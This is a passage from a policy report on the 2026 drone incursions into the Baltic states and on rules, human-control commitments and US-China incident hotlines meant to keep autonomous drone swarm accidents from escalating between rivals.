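The September drone shows why interference alone does not prove intent. Nausėda said Ukrainian electronic warfare had probably diverted the Russian drone on its way to Ukraine, and nobody suggests that Ukraine wanted it to reach Lithuania.

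Herem also lists human or technical mistakes in setting routes, and physical damage from Russian air defenses, as potential causes. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately planned flights through Estonian airspace. Herem said the recovered parts did not contradict this, but that does not confirm it. In May Estonia's previous defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, had asked Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible, and Poland's defense minister had urged precise flight paths. Both requests make sense only if Ukraine's own planning could reduce the number of incidents.

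Modris Kairišs, the Latvian officer who leads the armed forces' center for autonomous systems, raised the possibility that onboard software chose the oil depot in Rezekne. He said that some long-range drones search for targets programmed into them, and that the depot's tanks may have looked like oil tanks in Russia. This would explain why both drones hit nearly the same place, though Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* notes that officials had no direct confirmation. Two drones bound for the same target could also have received the same false shift in position, but then hitting oil tanks would be a coincidence.

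Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Schifrin and Kopelev of the American broadcaster PBS that two drones that investigators had examined were not of the autonomous type. She said the other findings were classified. The public evidence therefore makes the software explanation less likely, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

These explanations can overlap. A drone might lose its satellite signal to jamming and then search for a familiar-looking target. Just Security argues that Russia would be legally responsible even if it had not intended that result. In early December, Herem still had no confirmed explanation for the drone that crossed four countries on November 11.

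### Apologies, protests and threats

Ukraine quickly admitted that many of the drones were its own. It formally apologized to Finland in March, and its Foreign Ministry later apologized to Estonia and "all our Baltic friends," according to United24 Media. It also joined Lithuania in investigating the first crash. Latvia's military used debris from the drone that fell on March 25 to identify it as Ukrainian the same day.

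The Baltic governments directed their protests at Russia. The drones in the Rezekne strike were probably Ukrainian, but Latvia summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires, Dmitry Kasatkin, on the ground that they had come from Russian territory. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's statement that day, *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, held Russia responsible while acknowledging that investigators could not yet confirm the drones' origin. Latvia reasoned that Russia had started the war and was jamming the drones. If an incident involved only two rivals, with no third party to blame, a government that assigned responsibility before it knew the drones' origin would find it much harder to accept an innocent explanation later.

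Russia accused the Baltic states of taking part in the attacks. In early April, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Moscow had warned them not to open their airspace to Ukrainian drones and that they would face a response if they ignored the warning. Latvia and Estonia denied opening their airspace, and Meduza found no independent confirmation of the charge.

BECID's *How Russian Propaganda Fabricated a Drone Attack Narrative* (2026), part of an EU-funded project, traces the story to pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. A much larger channel, MASH, then falsely claimed that the Baltic states had "officially opened" their skies, and state television repeated the claim. In a companion study, BECID (2026) found that some versions of the story presented the incidents as a justification for war.

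Russia's accusations continued after the spring. Within hours of the Rezekne strike, Russia's Defense Ministry alleged that Ukraine was using Latvian airspace to attack St. Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Russia later threatened Latvia at the United Nations. On November 30 the Russian state outlet Vesti ran a headline saying that Russia would take Estonia's "hostile actions" into account in its military planning (linked in Nikolaev, *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*, 2026). Russia did not follow these threats with an attack on any of the accused states.

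### What kept the incidents small

The most helpful factor was that the drones belonged to Ukraine, which needs the support of the countries they entered. Ukraine therefore had strong reason to admit mistakes, and those countries had reason to believe it. From the first days, their governments told the public that Ukraine had not been targeting them.

NATO's response also gave Russia little to retaliate against. Fighter jets shot at drones inside allied airspace, and nobody attacked the transmitters in Russia that allied ministers blamed for the incursions. A rule that lets forces destroy intruding drones but not strike their apparent source would have the same effect in a swarm accident.

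Even unfriendly neighbors exchanged warnings. Belarus, Russia's ally, told Lithuania and Latvia on May 20 that drones might be heading their way, according to The Baltic Times' *Belarus warned Latvia and Lithuania of potential drone approaching their airspace* (2026). At 10:47 p.m. on November 10, Belarus told Lithuania through a "technical channel" that unidentified objects were approaching and that it was trying to neutralize them. Lithuania's defense minister, Kaunas, said in Pozirk's *Belarus warned Lithuania of approaching drones, Lithuanian defense minister says* (2026) that the two air forces regularly exchange such information. They did so even though smugglers' balloons from Belarus kept closing Lithuanian airports and Lithuania had formally protested to Belarus over the September drone.

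Luck also played a part. The drones hit a chimney and empty tanks, but they could have hit a control room or full tanks. The government fell even without a death in Rezekne, and a death there would have put it under far more pressure.

### What nearly failed

Defenders often detected the drones late or not at all. Estonia's radars pick up objects below 100 meters only intermittently, Herem said, and nobody knows when the drone whose wreckage turned up near Aakre on August 24 entered the country. More sensors would help, but Estonia would also need people to act on what they detect. Herem estimated that keeping the country's drone defenses ready around the clock in peacetime would require more than 1,000 people year-round. A government that cannot spare them may be tempted to let software decide when to fire, which would remove the human delay that made the 2026 incidents manageable.

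Public warnings reportedly came late in Latvia and reached only some of the affected areas in Lithuania. Emergency services in Rezekne received calls about a possible fire around 3:30 a.m., according to Kyiv Post's *Two Drones Crash in Latvia After Crossing From Russia*. According to a briefing by the EPP Group, the center-right bloc in the European Parliament, some residents said their phones warned them about an hour after they heard drones overhead. On October 18 Lithuania reportedly sent messages only to its northern districts, although the suspected drone had apparently come from Poland and crossed other areas first. The defense minister called this unacceptable and asked Poland for a joint investigation, according to Daily Baltic's *Minister demands answers over uneven drone alerts in Lithuania* (2026).

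It took longer to attribute the drones than to make accusations about them. Latvian police needed a day to establish that both drones had struck the depot, and by then Russia's Defense Ministry had published its own version. Lithuania's military handled this better in September. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026) reports that the military told the public that allied jets had shot down a drone and that it would "not rush to conclusions." This gave people the facts they needed at once without committing the government to a theory it might have to withdraw.

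### How a swarm between rivals would differ

Defenders mostly faced one drone at a time, or a few spread over several hours. Two fighters can chase a single drone across Lithuania, but they could not stop forty heading for one radar station. Forty would also look much more like an attack, and the Baltic incidents don't show how the same commanders would have judged them.

No automated weapon responded to another in these incidents. Pilots and commanders could hold fire over a city because nothing was shooting at them. The incidents therefore tested the detection and political stages of a crisis, but not a fast exchange of fire.

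Even for single drones, the record is too short to show that escalation is unlikely. If each of Estonia's 12 days had carried an independent 22 percent chance of escalation, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no escalation on any of them.

The September drone comes closest to an accident between rivals, because it was probably Russian and Lithuania is a NATO member. After Italian jets shot it down, Lithuania withheld judgment for a day and protested to Belarus, which the drone had flown in from. Lithuania's president then said publicly that the drone had probably been meant for Ukraine, which would mean Russia had not been attacking Lithuania. Lithuania could be patient more easily because there was only one drone and it had killed nobody.

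## Setting limits on swarms before a crisis

Operators may have only minutes to stop a swarm that goes wrong, so most of the rules that could help have to be written into the software and standing orders before launch. A government can adopt these rules by itself, declare them publicly or negotiate them with a rival. Each rule carries some military disadvantage and can still fail.

### Where swarms may fly and how others can recognize them

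A keep-out zone is an area, such as a strip along a border, that armed drones may not enter in peacetime. Its depth should depend on how long people need to react. Suppose B needs four minutes to notice a drone in the zone and three to reach A by telephone, and A then needs three more to recall it. At 180 kilometers an hour, the drone would travel 30 kilometers in those ten minutes, so the zone would need to be 30 kilometers deep. However, A could not fly armed patrols where it may most want them. In disputed waters, accepting a zone could also look like giving up a territorial claim.

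Tom Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine commander, therefore doubts that the United States and China would agree on permanent zones. In War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, he suggests that the two countries instead define types of areas where uncrewed craft would carry no weapons. Either military could then announce such an area when tension rose. Drones could still keep watch there, and a stray one would do far less damage.

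A keep-out zone fails when a drone miscalculates its position. False satellite signals can lead it across a border while its software calculates that it is still 15 kilometers short. Designers can reduce this risk by having the drone check its satellite position against another source, such as pictures of the ground, and turn back if the two don't match.

Separation distances, which set how far apart ships and aircraft should stay, work poorly for swarms because forty drones can each stay 500 meters from a destroyer and still surround it. A rule for swarms would also have to limit how many drones may approach together and how fast. Requiring more distance weakens surveillance, and it lets a rival's pilots push a swarm out of an area by flying at it if they know the drones always back away.

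Markings, lights and radio broadcasts would help B's officers identify what they see. Many ships and aircraft already broadcast their identity and position. Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024) lists such broadcasts among the things a rival can verify by comparing them with its own sensor data. But the broadcasts also help the rival aim, so commanders will want to switch them off in a crisis, when B needs them most. An outsider could imitate A's signal. Recognizing a drone's model does not establish whose it is either, because manufacturers sell the same systems to several countries.

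### When the radio link fails

Every uncrewed craft needs an instruction for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. All the usual choices have drawbacks.

| Instruction | Military cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Little | Nobody can stop a swarm that is heading for the wrong place |
| Circle and wait | The drones burn fuel and make easy targets | A swarm circling near a border may look like one preparing to attack |
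| Fly home | A rival can turn back a whole swarm with a jammer | False satellite signals can lead the drones somewhere else |
| Land or ditch | The owner loses the drones | They may come down on people or in the rival's hands |

In peacetime, flying home with weapons locked is probably the safest of these. In a war it would be nearly useless, because both sides would jam each other. CNAS expects jamming to make some autonomy necessary. Armed forces could therefore load one setting for peacetime and another for war, but a crew might load the wrong one. A government might also switch its whole force to the wartime setting early in a crisis, when an accident would do the most harm. Requiring a senior commander to approve the switch would make both less likely.

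Some drones in a swarm may lose contact before others. If half of the swarm turned for home, the other half might divide up the missing drones' targets and carry on. The rule should therefore apply to the whole swarm. For example, all the drones could lock their weapons once a tenth of them had lost contact with the operator.

A recall order works only if it reaches the drones. Permission that expires avoids this problem, because each drone can use its weapons only while it keeps receiving fresh coded approval. If none arrives for ten minutes, the weapons lock. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour could travel at most 30 kilometers after losing its link before its weapons locked. Jamming would therefore make a stray swarm safer, but in wartime it would also let the rival disarm the swarm. Neither method protects against someone who has stolen the codes. Requiring a code from a second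 person makes it easier to guard against a rogue officer.

Governments have accepted self-disabling weapons before. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A similar limit for drone warheads would protect people who found a lost drone the next day, if the mechanism worked. The owner would still worry about who recovered the drone. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it days later. A government might want lost drones to wipe their memory to protect its secrets, but that would also erase the best evidence that they had malfunctioned.

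### Limits on automatic return fire

A ban on all automatic fire is unrealistic, because a ship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the American Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defense systems have long been able to engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

A narrower rule would let machines shoot at incoming weapons but require a person to order any strike on the launcher, ship or base that seems to have fired them. In the simple model of escalation, this rule would end the automatic exchange.

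The rule could be a serious disadvantage in a real war. Shugart argues that, in the missile age, the first side to attack effectively usually wins at sea, and that one surprise salvo can make the smaller navy the larger one within minutes. A fleet that waits for approval may lose ships before they can fire. Commanders would therefore press to drop the rule just as a crisis became dangerous.

B also has no good way to check whether A follows such a rule. According to CNAS, a rival cannot readily verify how uncrewed craft will respond when attacked or closely approached. Even purely defensive fire can kill the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

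### The Black Sea collision and the gap in existing agreements

On March 14, 2023, Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighters dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, and that one of them struck it, sending it into the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had entered an area that Russia had closed to flights because of its war in Ukraine. Shugart writes that the Russian maneuvers would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew.

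The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in May 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. It requires ships to follow the international collision rules and to stay well clear of each other. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots must approach with great caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. The two sides must also give notice of dangerous activities at sea, usually three to five days ahead. They must exchange information about collisions and meet every year to review the agreement.

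However, it defines "aircraft" as manned craft, which leaves out the Reaper drone. Its definition of a warship includes a crew under naval discipline, so a drone boat may not count as one.

The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities comes closer to a swarm accident. The same two governments agreed to guard against four kinds of peacetime activity:

- entering the other side's territory unintentionally or in distress
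- using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering operations in an agreed "special caution area" in a way that could cause harm
- interfering with command networks in a way that could cause harm.

If an incident occurs anyway, both sides must resolve it without threatening or using force. The agreement covers stray equipment as well as people, so it seems to cover a lost drone. But its procedures rely on commanders and crews talking by radio, and a pilot who intercepts a drone may have nobody to talk to. It is also unclear whether jamming a single drone's control link counts as interfering with a command network. China is not a party to either agreement.

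The United States and China agreed to a memorandum on safe encounters in 2014 and added a supplement on aircraft in 2015. Both also follow the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. According to Shugart, the memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under it, commanders should not shine lasers at people, but it does not cover blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls. Other rules assume a crew; Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* mentions requirements for round-the-clock lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel cannot provide.

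Closing these gaps would probably not have saved the Reaper. CNAS concludes that confidence-building measures could not have stopped a pilot who meant to interfere. The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately shouldered American ships in the 1980s. Indian and Chinese troops fought deadly border clashes from 2020 onward despite agreements to limit forces there. CNAS says those agreements may still have saved lives, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. Clearer rules for drones would mainly prevent honest mistakes. If harassment was deliberate, the victim could at least protest a specific breach.

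### What CNAS proposes

Shugart assumes that armed autonomous craft will spread at sea and in the air whatever diplomats do, so the report proposes rules of behavior instead of a ban. It focuses on the United States and China in the Indo-Pacific over the next five to fifteen years and recommends three steps.

The United States would first declare that it will apply the existing safety rules to its own uncrewed craft. Up to nine partners, including Japan, Australia and the Philippines, would make matching declarations. The United States would then use its existing maritime talks with China to negotiate small amendments extending the current agreements to uncrewed craft.

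The last step is a fuller agreement. Both sides would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could contact uncrewed ones, and they would avoid blinding the other side's navigation sensors or control systems. Uncrewed aircraft would have to minimize hazards to other aircraft, and no uncrewed craft would carry nuclear weapons. Shugart also wants a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue," meaning that its owner no longer controls it. Such a notice could stop B from treating a malfunction as an attack. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same notice, so B would need evidence it could check.

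Either side could suspend any of these measures at any time, except the ban on nuclear weapons. That makes the package easier to accept, but the rules may lapse when they matter most. Requiring notice of a suspension would preserve some of their value, because the other side would know that drones might start behaving differently.

The report advises governments to focus on what they can observe, such as where drones fly, how they behave in routine encounters and, in some cases, whether they carry weapons. The nuclear ban does not meet this standard, because CNAS lists nuclear weapons aboard an uncrewed craft among the things a rival cannot readily verify. Verification will also be hard to negotiate. Americans tend to see it as a way to build trust, whereas China tends to want trust first and to fear that inspections favor the stronger side.

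### Whether to adopt the rules alone

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, tested the proposals in a tabletop game, in which experts talk through an invented crisis. Shugart developed it with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming program. In the game, set six years in the future, the United States sends an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea, and China and the United States both deploy large fleets of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft.

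The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. But the exercise also suggested that the rules might do little in a full-blown crisis. Shugart explains that each side might then use uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because destroying a drone sends a warning without killing anyone. A government sending such a warning will not worry about keeping a safe distance.

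Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons for the United States to act alone. It would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would pressure China. Even if Chinese craft behaved dangerously, American ones would not add to the confusion.

The last reason is the strongest, but its strength depends on what causes collisions. If each side's craft cause one collision in every 1,000 close encounters through their own bad behavior, a side that eliminates its share cuts the total from two to one. If collisions happen only when both sides behave badly, one careful side prevents them all. But good behavior won't prevent collisions if the rival is ramming drones on purpose, as the Americans say happened over the Black Sea.

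The first reason also weakens the case for a declaration. If American craft would follow the rules anyway, a declaration would hardly change what they do. Most of its benefit would come from letting China know what to expect, which works only if China believes it. The pressure on Beijing is the least certain benefit, and Shugart concedes that an American declaration might make China more suspicious.

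The case for setting limits before a crisis is strongest for rules that help even when the rival ignores them. Limits on automatic return fire are one example, because one side can dampen an exchange of fire on its own. The case is weaker for rules that a rival can exploit, such as a fixed distance at which drones always retreat, or weapons that lock whenever someone jams them. A government could still adopt such rules in peacetime and keep the exact thresholds secret.

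One game with one scenario is also thin evidence. Its result reflects the judgment of informed people and doesn't measure how often the rules prevent accidents. The field was small at the time. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop with a scenario exercise. The workshop was apparently part of the same project, which the charity's fund had supported with $100,000. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

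### Human approval for attacks on a major power

A government could also forbid any swarm to attack another major power until a senior person approves. This would delay attacks and make them depend on a radio link, which a rival could jam to block them. The rule also fails if the software does not recognize whose forces it is about to hit. For example, a drone that misidentifies a Chinese coast guard ship as a smuggler's boat could attack it without approval. Requiring approval for every strike in a defined area would prevent this, but it would also slow attacks on legitimate targets there.

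Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that a person asked by the machine to approve or veto a specific strike enters the process far too late. By then, software may already have picked the target and decided what the person sees. A stronger rule would also require people to approve the launch, the area and the kinds of target in advance.

The United States and China have moved toward a principle of human control, but they have put little of it in writing.

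| Meeting | What the leaders reportedly agreed or affirmed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" | The American account only |
| Washington, September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | The Chinese account |
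| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | An American minister's television interview |

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both governments' accounts of the 2024 meeting. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The September 2026 meeting also produced a plan for an incident channel, but the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

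The Shenzhen agreement is the only one of the four that clearly covers decisions about conventional weapons, but it is also the least firm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the day after the meeting, and Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent's wording also shifted. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. An attack by forty drones on a radar station might not count as major. Even if it did, a government could argue that the officer who launched the swarm an hour earlier was "involved."

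China's public position leaves similar room. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a defense ministry spokesperson says people must control "all relevant weapon systems" but does not make clear which systems are relevant. Earlier, CNAS (2022) reported that China had called for a ban only on autonomous weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can recall after launch, so a swarm that its operators could recall would fall outside the ban.

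Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University therefore wants the two governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control," so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings published their proposals together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). For swarms, a useful definition would have to specify whether approving the launch is enough or someone must also be able to stop the drones afterward.

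Their red lines mainly concern nuclear and cyber operations, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

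Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests extending human control beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, with unofficial talks to work out which ones (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Sun also advises against rushing into detailed military negotiations, because both sides closely guard information about these systems.

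That secrecy would make the red lines hard to apply to a swarm. A's planners need to know which of B's radars also warn of nuclear missiles, but telling them would give A a list of targets. B could instead ask for a keep-out zone around a larger group of sites, without revealing which of them serve its nuclear forces.

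## Setting up an incident channel that is answered in time

When a government's drones stray toward a rival, an explanation helps only if it arrives before the rival strikes back. Governments have kept direct lines for such messages since 1963, but they have found it easier to build the equipment than to get an answer. There is little evidence that a government can get an answer from a rival over any of these lines in the 20 minutes or so that a swarm might leave for a reply.

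### The written lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. As Lawfare recounts, the crisis convinced both governments that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow, and they agreed on a direct link in June 1963. The link was a teleprinter line. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes that text gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied. The American end is in the Pentagon's command center, and the two governments first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

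One message from that war resembles the one a stray swarm's owner would need to send. Israeli forces had mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and the US Navy was sending aircraft toward it. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

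The hotline let leaders talk but did not oblige them to report anything. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) added a duty to notify the other side immediately if an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, according to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament. Each side must also notify the other if early warning systems detect unidentified objects and this creates such a risk. Urgent requests for clarification go over the hotline, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

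A swarm agreement could copy two parts of this duty. It covers unexplained incidents, so a government has to report before it knows the cause. It also applies to the side whose sensors pick up something strange, so both governments have a reason to call. But it lets each side judge for itself whether an event creates a risk of war. A swarm agreement would work better with a trigger that a duty officer can check, such as an armed drone within 50 kilometers of the border that has been out of contact for two minutes.

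The United States and the Soviet Union later set up nuclear risk reduction centers to handle routine messages. A group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed in 1983 that such centers keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, according to the Stanley Center (2023), an American foundation. The American center, in the State Department, has had a direct line to the Russian military since 1988. Time reports that the center received thousands of notifications a year from Russia about weapons movements, warhead numbers and exercises.

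These messages follow fixed formats. An American agency drafts the notification, and watch officers proofread it and check that it complies with the treaty. Other staff then review it before the center sends it in English, and the receiving side translates it, according to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. The fixed format lets an officer in Moscow find the time and place before anyone has translated the rest. The center's work now extends beyond weapons treaties to international cyber incidents, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024).

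However, most of these notifications concern events planners knew about in advance. There is time for several rounds of review before a missile test next week, but not when forty drones are already in the air. The notifications also depend on treaties. Russia stopped sending notifications under the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A swarm channel would be less likely to be cut off if it had its own agreement.

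### A call answered in 2025 and a call refused in 2023

The Indian and Pakistani armies have a telephone line between their directors general of military operations. On May 10, 2025, after four days of air, missile and drone strikes, Pakistan's director called India's at 3:35 p.m. Indian time. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that they had agreed to stop all firing from 5 p.m. Within hours, each side accused the other of violations, but the fighting then died down.

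Answering the line was routine rather than a concession, because the two officers' staffs spoke on it regularly. In 2021 the directors had also used it to renew a ceasefire along the disputed border in Kashmir.

Even so, the call took almost three hours to arrange. According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan's diplomats in New Delhi requested it at 12:37 p.m., but the Pakistani side had technical trouble connecting, and the call then had to wait until the Indian director was free. American officials had also been urging both governments to stop, so the line alone did not end the fighting. The case is good evidence that rivals will use a familiar military line during a battle, but not that they can do so within minutes.

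The United States and China have had a defense telephone link since 2008. In early 2023 a Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States. China's foreign ministry said publicly that it was a civilian craft the wind had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down on February 4, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the link. Wei refused the call. China's defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

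This was close to the situation where an incident channel would be most useful. An uncrewed craft was in the wrong country, and its owner said publicly that it was there by accident but declined to discuss it on the military line.

Freeman and McFarland describe a pattern of delayed responses that began earlier. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. After an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. China-US Focus also describes the two countries' existing military mechanisms as dependent on the political atmosphere.

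A call on the defense link also requires 48 hours' notice, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Under that rule, even a willing minister could not use the link in time to respond to a swarm accident.

### Why Beijing may stay silent

Carla Freeman, director of the Foreign Policy Institute at Johns Hopkins University's school of international affairs, and Alison McFarland, a doctoral student at Princeton, suggest several reasons for China's silence. Good channel design can address some of them.

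Hierarchy is the easiest obstacle to design around. In the Chinese system, information flows mainly downward, and a junior official who talks directly to a foreign government risks accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to reply until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Freeman and McFarland therefore favor a text line, suggested by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, that lets the receiving side acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer could confirm that Beijing had received the warning without committing the government to anything.

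A second explanation is that Chinese leaders see crisis hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders." They object to American military operations near China, and believe that a hotline would make those operations seem safer and more legitimate. The agreement could state that a country using the line concedes nothing about territorial claims or anyone's right to patrol. That might make the agreement easier to sign, but the objection would remain, because a working line would make the patrols safer.

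No technical design can secure a timely answer from a government that wants its rival to stay uncertain. Chinese strategists have written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power. If that view prevails in Beijing, American commanders need standing orders that do not depend on a reply. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that American leaders may misread delays in Chinese responses. Both governments could agree beforehand not to treat silence as a sign of hostile intent, and an automatic receipt would at least show that the message had arrived.

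China does sometimes answer. In the fall of 2020, when China feared that the United States might start a military crisis before the American presidential election, General Mark Milley used the defense link to reassure his counterpart. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because it thought American military action might be imminent. By that reasoning, China would be more likely to answer a call about an American swarm approaching a Chinese radar station than one about a Chinese swarm approaching an American ship. But in 2020, unofficial contacts between experts had helped pass China's worries to the Pentagon, and a swarm would leave no time for such contacts.

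The evidence for all these motives is indirect, because it comes from a few crises and the writings of Chinese experts, not from the officials who declined the calls. Still, the pattern is clear enough that planners should not count on a quick conversation.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the visit, both governments announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, reproduces the two texts.

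| Item | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

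"Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same technology. Neither text defines an incident, which is the larger problem. A swarm running on simple coordination software might count as an AI incident in Beijing, but an American official might not think of it as "super intelligence".

American statements since then suggest that the channel mainly covers AI models, not weapons. Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says it covers serious incidents involving each country's models. Neither government has publicly said whether it also covers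 armed drones.

There is also no public sign that the channel works yet. A week after Bessent's speech, officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but by early December neither government had announced that the channel was open or had been used.

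Separately, the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Their officers met in Washington on November 2 and 3. According to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. China's defense ministry spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither account reported a signed memorandum or mentioned autonomous weapons.

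The two efforts could leave a gap. Officials on the AI channel might consider a stray swarm a military matter, while officers on the military line might have no one who can explain what its software did. The governments could close the gap by adding one sentence to both agreements to name armed autonomous vehicles and specify which office takes the first call.

### Jiang's military hotline and CATALINK

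Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries most about the two sides' automated cyber defenses reacting to each other in a loop. According to AsiaOne, a caller could use the hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation before the other side treated it as deliberate. The option to say "still under investigation" is especially useful because it lets a duty officer warn the other side without waiting for the findings.

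Karson and Koh would instead put the line in civilian agencies, arguing that politics disrupts military contacts more easily. They would limit it to technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions and theft by outsiders, and use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other. But an accidental swarm attack looks hostile at first. If B's officers had to decide which line to use, they might reject the accident line just when A needed it.

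Jiang's plan suits swarms better in one respect, because a military officer can find out whose drones are in the air and order them back. Karson and Koh note that a State Department official directs the American risk reduction center and that its deputy is traditionally an active-duty senior officer. A swarm center could adopt the same compromise, with a direct line from the deputy to the commanders who control the drones.

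CATALINK is meant to get messages through when ordinary networks have failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Use-Cases of Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024) describes it as an internationally driven, secure and resilient system for adversaries to use in a crisis. It would connect several governments through simple text devices built from open-source hardware and software, and each message would have more than one route. Each government could inspect the design, so none would have to trust equipment that a rival had built in secret.

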